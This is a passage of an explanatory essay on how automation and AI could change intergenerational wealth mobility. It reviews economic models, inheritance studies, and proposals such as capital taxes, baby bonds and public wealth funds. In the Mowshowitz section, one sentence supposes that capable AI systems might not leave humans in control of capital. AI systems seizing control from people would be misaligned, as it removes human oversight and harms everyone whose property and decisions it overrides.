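The 0.7 in this example is at the high end of what researchers have found. Charles and Hurst (2003), in *The Correlation of Wealth across Generations*, estimated an elasticity of 0.37 between the wealth of American parents and their children, before the children inherited anything. Adermon, Lindahl and Waldenström (2018), in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility and the Role of Inheritance*, found a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between the wealth ranks of Swedish parents and children. Bequests and gifts accounted for at least half of that correlation, and earnings and education for about a quarter.

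In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012*, Clark and Cummins (2015) followed families with rare surnames over five generations and estimated a much higher underlying elasticity, 0.70 to 0.75. They argue that comparing one parent with one child makes wealth look less persistent than it is, because a person's wealth at one moment is a noisy measure of the family's position.

If the capital elasticity were 0.37 instead of 0.7, the same shift from wages to capital would barely change the overall elasticity, from 0.39 to 0.38. The argument that automation would tie children's incomes more closely to their parents' therefore depends on capital income passing down families more reliably than wages do. Charles and Hurst's estimate of 0.37 leaves out bequests, so the true elasticity is probably higher. But all these studies are only a rough guide, because they compare parents' wealth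 with children's wealth, while the formula needs the link between parents' income and children's capital income.

In *Poor Little Rich Kids?*, a study of Swedish adoptees, Black, Devereux and colleagues (2020) found that upbringing affected children's wealth much more than anything determined before birth, such as a talent for making money. This was true even before the adoptees inherited, and inheritance further strengthened the link between their wealth and that of their adoptive parents.

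### When young workers cannot save

Parents could pass on nothing at all and automation could still hurt the next generation. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, built a model in which people live for two periods. The young do unskilled work, consume half their wages and save the rest by buying machines and acquiring skills. In old age they live on the returns and leave nothing to their children. Machines can do the work of the young, but they need skilled people to run them:

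output = 10 × (young workers + u × machines)^0.6 × skills^0.4

Here u is how much unskilled work one machine can do. (The paper gives both exponents as 0.5, but its results follow from 0.6 and 0.4.) Sachs and Kotlikoff then raise u from 1 to 10 without warning. The table shows the effects with and without a public fund.

| | Before | When machines improve | Long run | Long run with public fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
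| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 2.15 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 | 1.75 |
| Payment to each young person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.15 |
| Lifetime wellbeing of those then young | 5.76 | 5.70 | 4.58 | 16.40 |

Output nearly triples at first, from 18.1 to 51.9, and the old, who own the machines and the skills, get the gains. Young people's wages halve, so they save half as much. The next generation starts with fewer machines and fewer skills, and output falls to 22.7. That is still more than before the improvement, but everyone born from then on is about 20% worse off over a lifetime than their great-grandparents.

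In this example, once savers have adjusted, the wage is 6 × (2 ÷ 3u)^0.4, which depends only on how good the machines are, not on how much people save. The public fund leaves the economy with almost four times as many machines and skills, but the wage of the young stays at about 2, and they are better off only because the fund pays them. Extra saving doesn't raise wages here because the example assumes that a machine can replace a young worker completely. If machines still needed some unskilled help, it would.

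The government creates the fund by taking about a fifth of the old generation's machines when their value jumps. It keeps the number of machines in the fund constant and gives the young whatever the machines earn beyond the cost of replacing them. Even the generation that gives up the machines has a lifetime wellbeing of 10.5, compared with 5.8 without the improvement.

*Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell, Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Sachs, models a similar process with software. Young people in this model write code or work as priests, a job that machines cannot do. When code starts to last longer, demand for coders jumps, wages rise and the young save more. But old code piles up, and new coders have to compete with code written by people who have retired or died. Wages then fall, the young save less, and the economy can end up with so little capital that later generations are worse off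 than if code had never become longer-lasting.

In a related model, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found in *Robots* that better robots are more likely to hurt the young when people save little and readily switch to goods that robots can make. A small improvement can make later generations poorer, while a large one can make them richer. Redistribution between generations can again make everyone better off.

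These results depend heavily on parents leaving nothing to their children. Kotlikoff explains in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* that if parents cared about their descendants as much as many economic models assume, they would share the gains through bequests. He sees little sign of this in rich countries, and adds that one journal after another rejected *Robots Are Us* as too conjectural. Some parents do leave money, though, and their bequests would turn a gap between generations into a gap between families. The children of people who own machines would inherit the gains, while the children of people who own nothing would get only the lower wage.

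### If AI helps people move up

In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, young workers can always buy skills, but the price depends on their wages. AI might also change how easily people learn. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) simulates households that move between low-skilled and high-skilled work and save as a precaution. In the simulation, automation makes the economy more productive, cuts low-skilled pay and raises high-skilled pay. It also makes equipment obsolete sooner, so capital loses 19% of its value a year instead of 6%.

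Bayraktar kept the amount of automation fixed and changed only its effect on people's chances of moving up. The table compares each result with the same economy without automation, in which half the households are high-skilled.

| Effect of automation on skills | High-skilled households | Output | Capital | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder to move up | 31% | −22% | −20% | −51% |
| No change | 50% | +7% | +6% | −29% |
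| Easier to move up | 69% | +30% | +14% | −7% |

Whether output and capital rise or fall depends on this one assumption, for which there is no good evidence yet. Consumption falls in all three cases, because much of the extra output goes to foreign owners or is spent on automating and on replacing obsolete machines. Bayraktar chose the model's pessimistic settings for those costs rather than estimating them.

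In the optimistic scenario, with more productive AI and slower obsolescence, output rises by 44% and consumption by 18%, even though moving up gets harder. But low-skilled households with little wealth still consume 17% less than they would without automation. This is the most worrying result for poor families because it occurs even under optimistic assumptions.

The model is less informative about children than it may seem, because its households never die. Without automation, they also change skill level about every two years on average, so "skill" is more like having a good job than having an education. The model does show that a gain in the average does not have to reach the people at the bottom.

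### Trammell and Patel's argument

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, go much further than these models. They start from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that wealth tends to concentrate across generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. When people owned more machines, each machine was worth less without more workers to run it, so returns fell and wages rose.

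Under full automation, where machines can make everything people value and capital is plentiful, this correction stops because extra machines no longer need extra workers. The capital share then rises towards 100%, and income becomes at least as unequal as wealth. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, American income before taxes and benefits scores 0.42 and wealth 0.75. Stock ownership is even more concentrated, with an index above 0.9, and 42% of Americans own no stock. Poorer families hold their wealth largely in their homes, which are not used to build robots or run AI.

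Inheritance would then almost entirely determine a child's relative position. Today parents also pass on knowledge, habits and genes and pay for schooling, which matter because they affect what the child can earn. If nobody earns much from work, a child's wealth is the parents' wealth per child multiplied by the fraction they pass on. If rich and poor families passed on the same fraction and had the same number of children, the elasticity would be 1, compared with 0.7 in the earlier example. If the rich passed on a larger fraction, it would be higher still.

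Differences in saving would be enough to make families' wealth diverge. If all capital earns 10% a year, and one family reinvests 80% of its returns while another reinvests 40%, the first fortune grows by 8% a year and the second by 4%. After 30 years, the ratio of the first fortune to the second has tripled. Dividing the first fortune among three children instead of one would cancel that out, which is why Trammell and Patel expect family size to matter more if governments cap inequality.

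A family that spent its fortune could not earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. They also expect parents to give money earlier, since heirs would otherwise be poor until their parents died.

Poor countries would face the same problem as poor families. Over the past 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than the richest because foreign equipment and methods made their workers more productive. If workers no longer matter to production, a country's income depends on the capital it already has, and taxes within a poor country can do little for its children.

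### Human work and falling returns

Several critics doubt that work will lose its value. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Ben Thompson's reply in Stratechery, *AI and the Human Condition*, argues that people will go on preferring human company and things made by humans even if AI can do every job. If so, human work would be scarce in a rich economy and could pay very well. Trammell and Patel accept this reasoning, and say the labour share could even rise if people remained necessary for some important goods. But they doubt that buyers will keep preferring human work once machine-made alternatives are plentiful.

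In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) makes a different objection. He finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, but even if it reached 60% or 70%, labour would still receive 30% to 40%. Labour's share would vanish only if machines could replace people perfectly in every task, or if they kept earning enough to attract new investment however many there were.

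The second condition is hard to meet if machines become obsolete quickly. A machine that loses 8% of its value each year must earn 12% to give an investor a 4% return after costs. One that loses 30% a year, as some AI chips do, must earn 34%. Suppose the return on machines falls as they multiply but never drops below 20%. People would keep investing for ever in the first case, but in the second they would stop once the return fell to 34%. With a capital share of 70% and the same illustrative elasticities as before, the overall elasticity would be 0.61, which implies less mobility than today but not a society of heirs.

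Fortunes may also disperse as heirs divide them, spend them and invest them badly. Nekoei and Seim (2023), in *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?*, found that inheritances in Sweden at first reduce the share of wealth held by the richest, because even a modest bequest adds a lot to the wealth of someone who owns little. Within a decade the effect reverses, because less wealthy heirs spend most of what they inherit and rich heirs keep theirs. This fits Trammell and Patel's account better than their critics', although the Swedish heirs could still live on wages.

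In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the assumptions but disputes them. He sees no reason why AI systems that can do everything would leave humans in control of the capital, or why property rights would survive such a change. He also argues that inequality matters less than whether everyone has plenty, and that in a world that rich, a very small tax could support everyone. He grants that great wealth can turn into political power. This is the weak point in relying on a small tax, because the people who would pay the most would also have the most influence over it.

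### Taxing wealth and sharing it out

Taxes and public services can weaken the link between parents' and children's living standards even if inheritance stays the same. With the elasticity of 0.58, if the parents in one group are four times as rich as those in another group of equal size, the children's incomes might be $67,000 and $30,000. A 30% tax on both groups, shared out equally as cash or services, would leave the children with about $61,500 and $35,600, assuming the tax does not shrink anyone's income. The elasticity measured after the tax would be about 0.40.

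Trammell and Patel want a steep, progressive tax on capital in every country, because owners can easily move their investments to countries with lower taxes. If investors put all their new money in the country with the lower tax, that country will have twice as much capital as the other in about ten years if capital earns 5% a year, or in one year if it earns 100%. Albrecht replies that as long as firms need workers, less capital means lower wages, so a tax on capital would hurt the people it is meant to help. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tom Holden would tax consumption instead.

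Inheritance taxes have fewer drawbacks, because people care less about what their heirs get than about their own spending, and around half of what they leave is money they expected to need but died too soon to spend. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby. Mowshowitz thinks a tax on death would badly distort people's behaviour if it had to raise a lot of money.

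### Accounts at birth

The United States already has a version of the payment to every baby. The tax law of July 2025 created investment accounts for children, called Trump accounts. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Since 4 July 2026, families, employers and others have been able to add up to $5,000 a year in total. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and the child cannot normally withdraw it before the year they turn 18. After that, the account follows much the same rules as a retirement account. Michael and Susan Dell have pledged a further $250 each for 25 million children aged 10 or under who live in areas where the typical income is below $150,000.

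Baby bonds are a similar idea aimed at poor children. Connecticut invests $3,200 for each baby born since July 2023 whose birth was covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Between the ages of 18 and 30, the children can use the money for education, a home, a business or retirement if they still live in the state. Senator Cory Booker and Representative Ayanna Pressley have proposed a national scheme with $1,000 at birth and up to $2,000 a year after that for the poorest children, but Congress has not passed it.

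The table shows what each would be worth at 18 if the investments grew by 5% a year after inflation.

| Scheme | Money paid in | Value at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump account, government money only | $1,000 | $2,400 |
| Trump account, family adds the maximum | $1,000, then $5,000 a year | $143,000 |
| Connecticut baby bond | $3,200 | $7,700 |
| Proposed national baby bond, poorest children | $1,000, then $2,000 a year | $59,000 |

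Trump accounts could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor children, since few poor families can save $5,000 a year. They do give every eligible child some shares, which matters if returns to capital rise much faster than wages. But $2,400 would replace little of a lost wage, since it pays $120 a year at a 5% return.

No one knows yet how either scheme affects children's adult lives. The first Connecticut children turn 18 in 2041, and the first children to receive the $1,000 turn 18 in 2043. The best experiment so far is SEED for Oklahoma Kids, which began in 2007 and chose about half of some 2,700 newborns at random to receive a college savings account holding $1,000. By age 4, those children showed slightly better social and emotional development, with larger gains in disadvantaged families, and their mothers kept higher hopes for their education. These children have only just reached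 college age. The early gains are also hard to reconcile with the cash trials, in which much larger sums made no clear difference at the same age, unless a savings account changes parents' expectations in a way that monthly cash does not.

A more practical problem is that people may not claim their money. Britain's Child Trust Funds gave £250 to most children born between September 2002 and January 2011, and more to those from poorer families. In 2024 the tax authority said that more than 670,000 young adults had not claimed their accounts, which were worth about £2,200 on average. A fund that pays out automatically would avoid this.

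### Public wealth funds

Sachs and Kotlikoff propose a public fund of this kind, and Alaska already has one. The Alaska Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children, since 1982. The dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 per person. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that the dividend did not reduce the share of Alaskans with jobs, though more of them worked part-time. Norway's much larger oil fund supports the government's budget, so children there benefit through schools and health care instead of cheques.

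The closest evidence on how such dividends affect poor children comes from the casino money paid to Cherokee families, which combined a yearly dividend with something like a baby bond for each child. But each adult received $4,000 a year, far more than any account opened at birth would yield. To pay that much to each of the roughly 73 million children in the United States, a fund earning 4% would need about $7 trillion, nearly a quarter of annual national output. A government could build up the fund slowly or, as in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, take a share of the machines when their value jumps.
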